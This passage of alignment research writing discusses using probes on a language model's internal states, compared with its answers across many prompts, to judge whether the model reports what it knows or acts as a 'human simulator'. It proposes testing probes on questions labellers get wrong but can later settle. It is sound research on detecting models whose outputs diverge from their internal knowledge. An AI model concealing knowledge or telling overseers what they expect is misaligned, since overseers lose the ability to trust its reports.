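Using a probe together with answers to many prompts still narrows down what a divergence can mean. A probe may disagree with a single answer only because of how the prompt was worded. If it disagrees with a belief inferred from many prompts, after correcting for the shift each prompt causes, then either the states hold something that doesn't guide the model's answers, or the probe detects the wrong feature. Mallen and colleagues note that a probe can be useful even if it is no more accurate than the model's answers or human judgement, as long as it makes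 different mistakes.

To find out which of the two has happened, a researcher needs cases where the probe's answer differs from people's answers as well as the model's. In the Canberra example, the probe gives the answer any informed person would give, so its disagreement with the model is not evidence against a human simulator. Better evidence would come from questions that the labellers usually get wrong but that someone can settle later with more effort, for example by opening the vault. If the probe were usually right on those, it would have found something it couldn't have learned from its labels.
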